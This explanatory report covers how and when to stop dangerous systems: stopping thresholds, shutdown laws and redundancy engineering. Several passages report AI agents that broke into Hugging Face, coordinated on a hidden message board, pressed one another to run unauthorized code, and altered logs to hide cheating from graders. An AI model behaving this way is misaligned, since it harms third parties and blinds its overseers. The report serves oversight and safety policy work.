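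Stopping early has a price too, or operators would stop at every odd reading. Perez argues that the law on stopping AI systems has to settle what evidence justifies a stop. A simple inequality gives one answer. Let p be the probability, given the symptoms, that the danger is real. Let L be the loss that stopping now would avert, and C the cost of stopping, including any harm the stop does. Then stop when

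p × L > C.

A stop is justified if p, the chance of real danger, exceeds C/L, the cost of stopping divided by the loss it would avert. Nobody has to know p exactly to judge this. If stopping costs $2 million and would avert a loss of $45 million, p only has to be above about 4%.

People can often wait for a diagnosis, but waiting is worthwhile only if the diagnosis arrives in time and could change what they do. If every plausible cause calls for the same stop, as at Hugging Face, they can investigate the cause after stopping.

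Timing takes some arithmetic. Suppose p is 0.2, stopping costs $2 million and a real danger costs $1 million a minute. The operators can stop now, which costs $2 million for certain. Or they can wait t minutes for a perfect diagnosis and stop only if the danger is real. In that case there is a 20% chance that they lose t million while waiting and then pay the $2 million anyway, and an 80% chance that they pay nothing. Waiting is cheaper on average if

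0.2 × (2 + t) < 2,

which means that t has to be less than 8 minutes. With losses of r per minute, the general limit is t < C(1 − p)/(pr), and it shrinks quickly as the danger becomes more likely:

| Chance that the danger is real | Longest wait worth making |
|---|---|
| 5% | 38 minutes |
| 20% | 8 minutes |
| 50% | 2 minutes |
| 80% | 30 seconds |

The diagnosis here only has to distinguish a real danger from a false alarm, not identify the cause, but it can still be wrong. Suppose it mistakes one real danger in ten for a false alarm, and the danger then continues for 45 minutes. The expected loss from waiting is now 0.2 × (0.9 × (2 + t) + 0.1 × 45), and the limit falls from 8 minutes to about 4.

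Knight lost about $10 million a minute on average. The SEC does not estimate what disconnecting the router would have cost. Even if it had cost $20 million and staff had seen only a 50% chance that the trades were wrong, looking for the cause before disconnecting the router would have been worthwhile only if the search took less than about two minutes.

The inequality is more useful for guiding thought than for calculating an answer, because p is a guess for a failure nobody has seen before. The example also assumes that losses build up steadily. A pressure vessel may cause no loss until it bursts, and then the whole loss comes at once. In that case the process safety time matters most, since even a perfect diagnosis is useless if it leaves the shutoff valve too little time to close.

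### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI adopted a rule for stopping on suspicion. Software monitors the agents' written reasoning and actions, and the most severe alerts page staff at any hour. The company's technical report gives the breach of a critical security boundary as an example of a severe alert. If responders cannot show within 30 minutes of being paged that an alert is a false positive, they are expected to pause the activity, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). They may also end an experiment without waiting.

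An alert that responders can't explain leads to a pause, so they rightly don't have to show that the danger is real or work out what caused it first.

Pausing when the time is up also makes sense statistically, because an alert that responders still haven't cleared is more likely to be real. Suppose that one severe alert in five is real, and that within 30 minutes responders can clear four out of five false alarms without ever clearing a real one. Out of 100 alerts, 20 are real and 80 are false. After half an hour, 36 are left, including all 20 real ones, so the chance that a remaining alert is real has risen from 20% to 56%.

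Whether 30 minutes is the right length depends on how much harm the agents can do in that time. By the formula, if one alert in five is real, waiting is worthwhile only if half an hour of real danger would do less than four times the damage of a pause. If half of the alerts are real, it would have to do less damage than the pause. Pausing an evaluation usually does little damage, mainly idle computers and late results, so the wait is justified only if the agents could do little harm during it.

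Thirty minutes may be enough early in an incident. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have caught the agents and paged its security team more than a day before they breached Hugging Face, so half an hour would have mattered little. Once the attack was under way, it could have mattered a great deal. At one point an agent hesitated to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems, until another agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, a fifth of the time responders have. The responders' 30 minutes also start only when they are paged, which OpenAI aims to do within 30 minutes after the monitoring picks up the activity, so an hour could pass in all. Thirty minutes therefore makes sense as an upper limit. For a severe alert about something that can be paused with little disruption, by the formula, it is better to pause at once and investigate afterward.

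The rule also depends on someone classifying the alert correctly. On June 27, two weeks before the break-in, on-call staff at OpenAI traced a security alert to agents that were using an improvised message board to move through the company's network. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they still decided the evaluation did not need to stop. The alert was plainly not a false positive, but the new rule would have required a pause only if the alert had been classified as one of the most severe. In its August report, OpenAI was still working out which behaviors belong at each severity level.

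People may also fail to respond at all, like the riders who walked past the escalator's stop button. OpenAI is building a system to terminate evaluations when nobody answers a page, and it eventually aims to have severe problems trigger a shutdown without a human decision.

### When the symptoms mislead

Acting on symptoms works only if the failure has not also corrupted the readings. A lamp in the control room at Three Mile Island showed that the relief valve had received the signal to close, and the operators took this to mean it was closed. That is why Morgenstern and colleagues prefer a reading that shows the equipment has responded. At Fukushima Daiichi, the power failure also blacked out the instruments. Knight's main tool for monitoring risk fell behind when trading was heavy, so it was inaccurate on the morning the router flooded the market with orders.

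Nobody in those three cases was trying to falsify anything, but an intruder or an AI system might. OpenAI found that its models sometimes tried to erase or alter their own outputs and message logs to hide cheating from the automated graders. None of the attempts it observed to alter the record of the models' actions affected the logs that the graders and monitors used, but that does not justify relying on logs that the models can reach. The readings that trigger an override should come from instruments or records that the system being stopped cannot change, whatever has gone wrong with it.

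Slow change is harder to deal with because a reading may never cross the limit. The air at Lac-Mégantic leaked out too slowly to set off the train's emergency brakes. At La Porte, the workers had grown used to the smell of methyl mercaptan in the unit, so it no longer alarmed them. OpenAI's models increasingly cheated and shared data without permission as training went on. One OpenAI team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not recognize the significance of this. OpenAI now says some of the early signs should have triggered an earlier response.

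A designer can catch some drift by choosing a different measurement. A monitor that compares each day with the day before, and sounds an alarm if the level jumps 10%, will miss a rise of 1% a day, even though that doubles the level in 70 days. Comparing each day with a fixed starting point would catch the rise within ten days. Adding up small discrepancies also helps, for instance by keeping a running total of how many more orders a router has sent than received. Both methods need someone to decide beforehand what to measure and what counts as normal, so drift in a quantity nobody chose to measure will still go unnoticed.

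## Who may order a stop, and what the law requires

On June 27, 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff decided that an evaluation could continue despite a security alert, and nobody outside the company was clearly in a position to overrule them. According to Perez, no US law written for AI gives anyone the power to halt a running system. Every override raises the question of who may order a stop, and the answer affects both missed stops and false ones.

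### Anyone present, or only qualified people

Anyone may press the red button on an escalator. Perez explains that this works because the danger is easy to recognize and stopping is generally safe. In a process plant, an abrupt stop can cause the release it was meant to prevent, so trained operators shut the plant down in a set order. On a railway, one halted train affects others, so stops need coordination across the network.

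The inequality for stopping on suspicion, with its threshold of C/L, also helps decide who may order a stop. Suppose a needless escalator stop costs $1,000 on average, counting the occasional injury, and a warranted one averts a loss of $10 million. A one-in-10,000 chance of danger then justifies a stop, and the chance is far higher when someone sees a person trapped in the steps. For shutting down a plant, the threshold might be 4%. An experienced operator may be able to tell a 1% chance from a 10% chance, but a visitor who smells something odd can't.

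Letting anyone press the button also causes more false stops. If 1,000 people pass it each day and one in 10,000 presses it for no reason, the machine will stop needlessly about once every ten days. But someone is also more likely to stop the machine in a real emergency. If ten passers-by each had a 20% chance of pressing the button, and they decided independently, the chance that at least one would press it is about 89%.

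Bystanders do not decide independently whether to act, since each person who walks past makes walking past look normal. At Davis station in Massachusetts, where a man died after the escalator caught him in February 2026, riders walked past on the adjacent stairs. Two of them pulled at him briefly and moved on, and the first call for help came after about twenty minutes. Some people were evidently willing to help, but none of them used the emergency stop button. One death doesn't show that bystanders usually fail to help. Perez cites research on public conflicts in which at least one bystander intervened in nine cases out of ten, although intervening in a conflict doesn't depend on noticing a button.

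Reserving the stop for trained people doesn't guarantee that they will use it. An airliner's approach is unstable if, for example, the plane is too fast or too high when it reaches a set height above the runway. Airline rules then require a go-around, in which the pilots abandon the landing, climb away and try again. Pilots have the training and authority to do this, and the trigger is clear and doesn't depend on why the approach went wrong. Yet the Flight Safety Foundation, an aviation safety group, found that pilots go around in only about 3% of unstable approaches.

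HSE's working assumption, that an operator in a well-designed system fails to act one time in ten, would be far too optimistic here. This is probably because an operator facing an alarm usually has little to gain by ignoring it, whereas a pilot close to the runway wants to land, expects to land safely and nearly always does. The 3% measures compliance with a rule rather than accidents avoided, and because a go-around has risks of its own, some of those landings may have been the safer choice. Anyone who gives an expert sole control of a stop should therefore ask what the expert loses by using it.

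Which arrangement is better also depends on the cause:

- A random hardware fault often has effects that people on the spot can see, so anyone present may be the best judge, provided that stopping is safe.
- A design error may be hardest to see for the people who share the assumption behind it. At La Porte, workers treated the high-pressure alarms as routine. An outsider with the right to stop the unit might not have.
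- An intruder can abuse a button that is open to everyone, so a remote stop needs some check on who is ordering it.
- An AI system pursuing the wrong goal may look normal to everyone except the staff who can read its logs. Those staff usually work for the company that wants the system to keep running.

A designer who doesn't know the cause of failure in advance can combine the two arrangements by letting many people start a limited, harmless pause and a few qualified people order a full shutdown. The pause should hold even if the person in charge of the work disagrees, because that person is in the same position as the pilot near the runway.

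### How often anyone stops a harmful AI system

Perez examined about 1,400 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI. Two language models from different laboratories independently coded each case under a protocol fixed in advance. Nothing stopped the system in roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents Perez kept for the analysis.

Perez asked what was missing in cases where a stop had been possible but did not happen. With deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scores, it was mostly authority. Someone had a practical way to intervene, but nobody had a clear right to use it. With vehicles, robots and AI agents, it was mostly the technical means. Stops nevertheless became more common as systems became more autonomous. Both findings can be true, since people may try harder to stop an autonomous system and still lack the means when their attempts fail.

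The 80% figure is easy to misread. The database probably underrepresents successful stops, because a stop that works before anyone is hurt rarely becomes an incident report. Reports may also omit that a company quietly switched something off. In other cases there was little left to stop. For example, a deepfake that has already spread keeps doing harm after the software that made it is shut down.

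Agreement between the two coders is also weaker evidence than it seems, because language models learn from much of the same text and can misread a report in the same way. Whether a stop "was possible" is a judgment about something that didn't happen, often based on a short news story. The division between cases where nobody had the authority to stop the system and cases where nobody had the means is more useful than the 80% figure, although it rests on the same judgments. If this division is roughly right, a law that only gives someone the authority to stop AI systems would help with fraud and deepfakes but do little about robots and agents. For those, the law would also have to make companies build the means to stop them.

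### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 a US government order to restrict access to two AI models led to their complete withdrawal. The AI company Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9. It offered Claude Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, only to a limited number of users who defend computer networks or run infrastructure. On June 12 the Commerce Department issued an export-control directive that suspended access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those who worked at Anthropic. Anthropic had no way to separate its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Perez cites an Axios report that the company had 90 minutes to take Fable 5 down.

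The government cited a demonstrated method of bypassing the model's safeguards but disclosed no specific national-security finding, and the directive remains unpublished. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. It then trained a classifier, a filter that checks requests, to block the method. Access returned in stages, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on July 1, after almost three weeks.

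If the government was right, the cause was a design error in the safeguards, which the eventual fix addressed. The order instead restricted access by nationality, presumably because export controls regulate who may receive a technology. A foreign hospital using Fable 5 to summarize its records lost access, but an American planning to misuse the flaw would have kept it if Anthropic had been able to follow the order exactly.

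Perez points out that the technical means of stopping the model existed. The two sides disagreed about who should have the authority to stop it, what evidence should be enough and who should make the final decision about its safety. But the technical means were also less selective than the order. A company that wants to avoid a total shutdown has to build controls for cutting off one group of users, or one ability of the model, before an order arrives, because ninety minutes isn't long enough to build them.

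### What the law requires as of December 2026

Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found binding requirements about stopping in only seven. None of the seven fully specifies how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when operation may resume. Two existing laws, one in the European Union and one in South Korea, differ considerably from the main American proposals in how they approach stopping.

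| Measure | Status | Who may order a stop | On what evidence | Cause assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14(4)(e) | Law | The person overseeing the system | Not specified | None |
| Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, Article 60 | Law | The head of a central government agency, by request | Urgent danger to life or body | None |
| US AI Kill Switch Act | Bill in a House committee | The Secretary of Homeland Security | A "covered incident" has occurred | Mostly an AI system defying its operators |
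| California's September order | Issued | Nobody, as it only asks for proposals | None | "Rogue" AI models |
| California's November recommendations | Proposal | The state, if the company refuses to act | An emergency | None named |

The EU rule applies to high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or in running critical infrastructure. The system's provider must build in a stop button or something similar, and the organization that uses the system must make sure someone oversees it. Article 26 also requires that organization to suspend use when it has reason to think the system presents a risk. Perez criticizes the act for requiring the button without settling who may order its use or on what evidence. Article 79 allows national authorities to order a risky system off the market, but they have to evaluate it first, so this power is poorly suited to emergencies. The stop-button rule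 was due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to December 2027 at the latest.

Korea's law lets an agency head request an emergency shutdown when it is needed to prevent urgent harm to someone's life or body. The company must comply unless it has a legitimate reason not to. The test concerns only the danger, so the agency doesn't have to find out whether a bug, an intruder or the AI system itself caused it. The test is narrow enough to exclude the attack on Hugging Face, which threatened nobody's life.

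The American bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), is much more detailed. The text posted by its sponsor would require a covered company to be able to stop its model from running, cut off all users or particular accounts, and shut the model down. The bill covers models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop, if the company offers them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. The company would have 15 days to report an incident. The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, could then order a proportionate response, up to a full shutdown. Defying the order could cost the company $20 million a day.

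A covered incident can take four forms:

1. Someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
2. The system does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
3. The system conceals an ability, intention or action from whatever monitors it or shuts it down.
4. The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

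Only the second depends purely on consequences, so it alone works for every cause. Suppose an agent at an electricity company starts switching off substations, and the damage so far is $20 million. To use the fourth, officials would need grounds to say that the agent was pursuing a goal of its own and hadn't just misread a faulty sensor. They would have to diagnose the problem before ordering a stop, which the nuclear industry learned to avoid after Three Mile Island. The bill does ask the department to consider requiring graduated measures, such as slowing a model down, when there is a credible risk of an incident. But the power to issue emergency orders begins only once an incident has occurred.

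All four also exclude anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face breach, which prompted much of the interest in the bill, began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not yet released. The bill might therefore not have covered it. OpenAI's critics could answer that the agents' activity no longer counted as testing once they were on another company's servers, because the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment. They would still have to explain how the bill could cover an unreleased model, since it applies only if the company offers the model to others.

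Even without those exclusions, a stop order has to be directed at someone, so the department could not have ordered OpenAI to stop until somebody had traced the agents to the company. By then, Hugging Face had already shut the agents out.

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on July 23 as H.R. 9917. In late November it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January. Otherwise the sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, when Lieu will be part of the House Democratic leadership.

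*Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes a second bipartisan bill, the FRONTIER Act, which focuses on audits and transparency reports. The bill matters here mainly because, as introduced, it would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. A summary that one sponsor published on November 19 describes a version that would let states keep stricter laws, but the sponsors had not yet published matching bill text.

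That dispute affects California, where Governor Gavin Newsom has changed course. In 2024 he vetoed a bill that would have required developers to be capable of a "full shutdown" of their models. *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (Kuang, 2026) reported on September 18, 2026 that he had ordered state agencies to develop safety rules for AI. The order started work on a kill switch for "rogue frontier models" (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order*, 2026), but gave nobody the power to use one.

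The recommendations that followed on November 18 no longer depend on a model having gone rogue. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) proposes that companies develop verified procedures for shutting down their models and that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could use this power when a company refuses to act, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). Developers of large systems would also have to demonstrate that they can shut a model down, and companies would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report a critical incident.

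Legislators can introduce bills from December 7. Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026) reports that Xavier Becerra, who succeeds Newsom in January, has promised to move quickly. AVERI, which works on outside audits of AI, wants Newsom to call a special session or use existing powers instead of waiting.

### The argument over public shutdown powers

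Supporters of a public power to order a stop argue that developers have an incentive to delay. A developer that stops its model loses money, customers and perhaps its lead over competitors, while much of the harm from not stopping falls on other people. In the inequality, the developer bears nearly all of C but only part of L, so it will tend to stop too late even if it judges the danger correctly. A public official may have other biases but doesn't have this one, and giving the official this power means that at least two separate organizations can order a stop.

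The Fable 5 episode is another reason for a specific law. The government already acts when it is worried enough, using whatever powers it has. In this case it used an export control, which was a bad fit. Anthropic itself accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, provided it used a transparent and fair statutory process based on technical facts.

Critics reply that the proposed laws don't yet provide such a process. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Frazier and Klaassen (2026) object that it remains unclear who would order a stop, what it would shut off and when it would be justified. The Kill Switch Act specifies who would order a stop, but its definition of loss of control makes it hard to tell when one would be justified. Read literally, the definition covers an AI system that "pursues a goal" nobody intended, which could describe an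 agent that breaks into a bank or one that books the wrong flight. A test based on actual or imminent serious harm would be harder to apply too broadly and would also work when nobody knows the cause.

A vague trigger is more dangerous if officials want to misuse it, for instance to pressure a company that has displeased them. The bill offers some protection by requiring a report to Congress after each order and letting the company challenge the order in a federal appeals court. The company also has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider. The Secretary then has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. The order stays in force in the meantime. This makes sense in a real emergency, because a dangerous model could do a great deal of harm during a week of argument, but a company could also lose a week's business to a mistaken order before the Secretary answers.

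Stopping a model can also harm everyone who depends on it. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) raises the problem of keeping businesses running after a shutdown order. The bill directs the department to consider backup systems, earlier versions of the model and the risk to critical infrastructure, but only when it writes the general rules for shutdown capability. An emergency order has to be proportionate to the "nature and immediacy" of the incident. That phrase does not require the Secretary to weigh the harm from the stop itself, which could be large if hospitals or utilities use the model. Adding that harm to the test would be a simple improvement.

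Some doubt that a government power to order a stop would work. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) notes that it would still depend on the cooperation of private companies, and that future models might be able to bypass it. An order could also come too late. The intruders were inside Hugging Face for two days, so even a report filed within California's proposed 48-hour deadline could have arrived after the attack was over. A government order is therefore more useful against a company that refuses to stop, or a danger that lasts for weeks, than against a fast attack. To stop a fast attack, the people already watching the system need the authority to shut it down themselves.

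Hale (2026), in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, reported in September that the UK government had rejected calls for a kill switch. The headline quotes the argument that the country would still be at the mercy of systems "created in the US". An order from London could not force a model running in Texas to shut down, so the argument is a fair objection to relying on a British switch alone, but a weaker reason to have no switch. Britain could still require companies operating there to stop the systems they run, and could cut off British users' access to a foreign model. British organizations can also revoke the credentials for their own machines, as Hugging Face did, without waiting for a government order.

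## Keeping the override separate from the system it stops

An override has to work at the moment someone orders a stop. Goteti calculated a rate of one vessel rupture in 100,000 years by multiplying the failure figures for the controller, the trip and the relief valve, which is correct only if no single cause can disable all three at once. Real equipment shares power supplies, software and repair staff, so a designer has to estimate how much of the calculated protection would be lost if something shared went wrong.

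### Common-cause failure and the beta factor

Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, divide a common cause into a root cause, which damages the parts, and a coupling factor, which exposes several parts to the root cause. For example, a technician's wrong calibration method is a root cause, and having the same technician calibrate every transmitter on a vessel is a coupling factor, because all the transmitters will then read wrong together. Removing either one prevents the joint failure, so separation, which removes coupling factors, is useful even when the designer can't predict the root cause.

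The usual way to put a number on this is the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. It splits the failure rate λ of each channel into two parts:

λ = (1 − β)λ + βλ.

The first part covers faults that affect only one channel, and the second covers faults that disable all the channels together. β is therefore the fraction of a channel's faults that come from a shared cause.

A stop channel might develop dangerous hidden faults at a rate λ of 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, or about one every 57 years. If staff test it once a year, the test interval τ is 8,760 hours, and the channel's average chance of failure on demand is λτ/2 = 0.0088.

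Now add an identical second channel, with either one able to stop the system. If the two fail independently, the chance that both have failed at time t after a test is (λt)². Averaged over the year, this comes to (λτ)²/3, or 0.0001. (Squaring the single-channel average, as Goteti does, gives a slightly lower figure. It misses the fact that both channels are most likely to be broken late in the year.)

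With shared causes, Rausand and Lundteigen's formula becomes

[(1 − β)λτ]²/3 + βλτ/2.

For β = 10%, the first term is 0.00008 and the second is 0.00088. The total is 0.00096, almost ten times the figure for independent channels, and the shared cause accounts for more than 90% of it.

| Arrangement | Average chance of failure on demand |
|---|---|
| One channel | 0.0088 |
| Two channels, independent | 0.0001 |
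| Two channels, β = 10% | 0.00096 |
| Three channels, β = 10% | 0.00088 |
| Two channels, β = 5% | 0.00053 |
| Two channels, β = 10%, tested every six months | 0.00046 |

Adding a third copy barely reduces the risk, while halving β or the test interval cuts it roughly in half. The model slightly understates the benefit of a third copy because it assumes that a shared cause always disables every channel. More frequent testing helps only if the test can reveal the fault.

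The result depends heavily on β, which is hard to know. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, has a checklist of 37 questions that yields β values of 1% to 10% for sensors and final elements, and 0.5% to 5% for logic solvers. Rausand and Lundteigen report complaints that many of the questions are ambiguous and that nobody has explained the scores.

Field data suggest higher values. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, reviewed about 12,000 maintenance reports from six Norwegian oil and gas installations and estimated a β of 12% for shutdown valves, 15% for gas detectors and 20% for fire dampers. The industry's data handbook had listed 5% to 7% for these groups, and all the new values are above the top of the IEC range. The exact values are uncertain because results varied widely between installations, some of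 which had no common-cause failures in certain groups. The researchers also counted valves that failed together in different parts of a plant, where neither was a backup for the other. Still, the older values look too low. SINTEF, the institute that ran the study, has since updated the handbook.

The difference is enough to make Goteti's improved design miss its target of one failure in 100 demands. His second shutoff valve had brought the override's chance of failure down to 0.008. With a β of 12%, the two valves contribute 0.0086 and the whole override comes to 0.014, or about one failure in 71 demands. To meet the target, the plant would have to test the valves more often or use two that don't fail in the same way.

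Designers should account for a known shared part separately in the calculation rather than include it in β. Hauge and colleagues describe several emergency valves that all needed power from the same hydraulic unit to close. During a fire, some of them closed too slowly, probably because a recent overhaul had left air in the unit's lines.

For design errors, β can reach 1. VTT, a Finnish research institute, says analysts typically use that value for identical copies of a program because they tend to fail together. The second channel in the example then adds no protection, and the chance of failure goes back to 0.0088. No measured β applies to an intruder, who may deliberately attack the safety controllers. The model also leaves out the dependence that comes from not knowing which cause is at work.

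### The breakers at Salem

In February 1983, a shared cause defeated the automatic shutdown at the Salem 1 reactor in New Jersey. Two circuit breakers in series carried the current that held up the control rods, so opening either one would drop the rods into the core. Each breaker had two devices that could open it:

- An undervoltage attachment opened the breaker when the attachment lost its current. This was de-energize-to-trip.
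- A shunt coil opened the breaker when it received current.

The automatic signal went only to the undervoltage attachments. The manual signal went to both devices, as the NRC's *Bulletin 83-01* (1983) explains.

On February 25, the reactor was starting up at 12% power when the water level in a steam generator fell too low. The protection system correctly signaled both breakers to open, but the latches in both undervoltage attachments stuck. About 25 seconds later the operators tripped the reactor by hand, and the shunt coils opened the breakers.

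The same thing had happened three days earlier, at 20% power, and nobody had noticed. That time the operators saw the level dropping and manually tripped the reactor about three seconds after the automatic signal, according to the NRC's *LER No. 272/83-011 and -012*. Staff looked into why they had done so but missed the failed breakers. They found the first failure only on February 26, when questions from an NRC team led them back to the computer printout. The NRC fined the owners $850,000, its largest fine up to then, for restarting the plant with the breakers broken, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #106*.

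The manual trip shut the plant down, but it also hid the fault, because a shutdown looks much the same whichever coil triggered it. A routine test that operates both devices at once can hide a fault in the same way.

The NRC's *Issue 75* attributes the failures to excessive wear from improper maintenance. Westinghouse, which supplied the breakers, had recommended in 1974 that plants clean and lightly lubricate the mechanism, initially every six months. Single breakers had already failed this way at four other plants and, on two recent occasions, at Salem. These failures were warnings that both breakers could stick for the same reason, but they could be mistaken for proof that having two breakers worked, because the other breaker opened each time and the automatic shutdown still happened.

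The NRC's retrospective risk analysis uses standard figures of a 0.0015 chance that the first breaker fails and a 0.19 chance that the second fails once the first has. Together, these mean that both breakers fail about once in 3,500 demands. If their failures were independent, both would fail about once in 440,000 demands.

After Salem, the NRC required plants with Westinghouse or Babcock & Wilcox reactors to send the automatic signal to the shunt coils as well. It also told all plants to test each trip device separately. Using both coils was a cheap way to add diversity, meaning protections that work on different principles. But both coils open the same breaker, so neither would help if the breaker jammed shut.

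### What the 1984 rule requires

The NRC went further in June 1984 with a rule known as 10 CFR 50.62. It deals with an expected disturbance, such as a loss of feedwater, followed by a failure of the automatic shutdown. The current text, in eCFR's *Requirements for reduction of risk from anticipated transients without scram (ATWS) events*, depends on the type of reactor:

- Every pressurized water reactor needs separate equipment that starts the emergency feedwater and stops the turbine.
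- Those made by Combustion Engineering or Babcock & Wilcox also need a second shutdown system that cuts power to the control rods.
- Every boiling water reactor needs a second way to drive in the rods, an automatic trip for its recirculation pumps, and a system that can inject a solution of boron, which absorbs neutrons.

The feedwater equipment and the additional shutdown systems must be diverse from and independent of the normal shutdown system. The boron differs most from the normal system because it can end the chain reaction without moving the rods, whether a breaker, a software error or bent metal has stopped them.

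Salem has a Westinghouse reactor, so the rule did not require it to have a second shutdown system. The extra feedwater equipment instead limits the damage if the rods stay out. The rule requires diversity only from the sensors' output onward, so the two systems may use the same sensors, and a false reading could cause both to fail. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Anticipated Transient Without Scram* argues that the rule came too late, after other measures had already reduced the danger.

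The process industry has similar guidance. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/IEC 61511-2* (2008), which reprints a 2003 international text that has since been replaced, gives the example of an override that fails about once in 3,300 demands. Two such overrides would share technology, specifications and people, so the standard calls it incorrect to multiply their failure probabilities and conclude that both would fail about once in 11 million demands. If a shared cause accounted for even 10% of each one's failures, the pair would fail about once in 33,000 demands.

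The guidance suggests pairing the first override with a cruder one made of a single switch, a relay and one final element. The cruder override alone fails about once in 130 demands. Together, the two would in theory fail about once in 430,000 demands, and somewhat more often in practice because of whatever they still share. So a second override that is 25 times less reliable than the first can be a better backup than an exact copy.

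Diverse overrides must each be able to prevent the accident alone and in time. A level sensor is a poor backup for a pressure sensor if the vessel could burst before the level gets high. The overrides must also differ enough that they are unlikely to fail in the same way. Two makes of pressure sensor offer little diversity if both connect to the vessel through the same kind of fitting, which may clog in both cases. Rausand and Lundteigen note that some industries avoid diversity because the added complexity can lead to maintenance errors.

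### Toyota and the brake override

A brake override cuts engine power when the driver brakes, even if the accelerator is still down. It works equally well whether the pedal sticks or is caught under a floor mat. Whether it would also work for a software fault depends on where the designers put it. This became important in a dispute over Toyotas that accelerated when their drivers didn't intend them to.

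In 2011, a NASA team working for NHTSA, the US road safety agency, found no evidence that an electronic malfunction had caused the large unintended accelerations, the U.S. Department of Transportation announced. Sticking pedals and floor mats remained the only known causes, Automotive Fleet reported. NHTSA still planned to propose a rule requiring brake overrides. The Secretary of Transportation said flatly that there was no electronic cause, but NASA had warned that failing to find proof did not mean such a fault was impossible (reproduced in DSHR's Blog, 2019).

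Two years later, an Oklahoma jury heard *Bookout v. Toyota*, a case about a fatal crash in a 2005 Camry. Michael Barr, an embedded-software expert, testified for the plaintiffs. According to Safety Research & Strategies (2013), Barr concluded that the car more likely than not accelerated because a software task, one of the programs on its main processor, had stopped running. Barr called this task, named Task X in the court record, the "kitchen-sink" task because it did so much, including controlling the throttle and the cruise control.

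NASA had described five fail-safe modes in the Toyota, ranging from limiting engine speed to shutting the engine off. EDN's *Toyota's killer firmware* reports that one task handled all five, so if that task stopped with the throttle open, the fail-safes stopped too. The car also had a watchdog timer, which is supposed to restart a processor that has stopped working properly. Ideally, every task has to check in with the watchdog to prevent a restart. In the Toyota, a routine timer signal was enough to prevent one, so the watchdog could fail to detect that a task had stopped.

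The jury awarded $3 million, split equally between the driver and the dead passenger's family, and Toyota settled before the jury decided on punitive damages. The 2005 Camry had no brake override, and Barr testified that adding one would have been very simple, according to Middleboro Review's *Embedded Expert* (2013).

Barr said that the team had found the software defect that NASA had looked for and could not find (Center for Auto Safety, *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration*, 2013). Philip Koopman, another expert witness for the plaintiffs, identified two gaps in NASA's work. NASA had examined the main processor but not the second one that monitored it. It had also credited the 2005 car with error-correcting memory that the car did not have, apparently because Toyota said it did (Koopman, 2014). However, an article in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2016) argued that the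 trial evidence did not support Barr's account of how the crash happened.

NASA's failure to find a fault and Barr's discovery of a possible one are compatible, and neither establishes what happened in that Camry. A jury decides which side is more likely to be right, which is a lower standard than an engineer would want. But the criticism of the design doesn't depend on the crash. A safeguard that runs inside the task it guards can't protect against the failure of that task, and this would apply to a brake override as well:

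| Cause | Override inside the throttle task | Override on its own processor, with its own way to cut engine power |
|---|---|---|
| Floor mat traps the pedal | Works | Works |
| Pedal sticks | Works | Works |
| Throttle task dies with the throttle open | Fails | Works |
| Brake sensor fails | Fails | Fails, unless it has a second brake sensor |

Toyota later added a brake override to some recent models through a software update. The override handles the two mechanical causes at very little cost. Whether it also handles a software fault depends on how separate it is from the code that controls the throttle.

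### Programs written separately

If the problem is that the override and the controller share a program, the obvious solution is to have different people write each one. N-version programming goes further by having several teams write the same program from one specification, with the system following the majority. Engineers had hoped that independent programmers would make independent mistakes.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. They worked from the same specification, whose errors had been corrected during earlier use, and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass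 200 random tests before the researchers accepted it. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more test cases and compared the answers with those of a trusted reference program.

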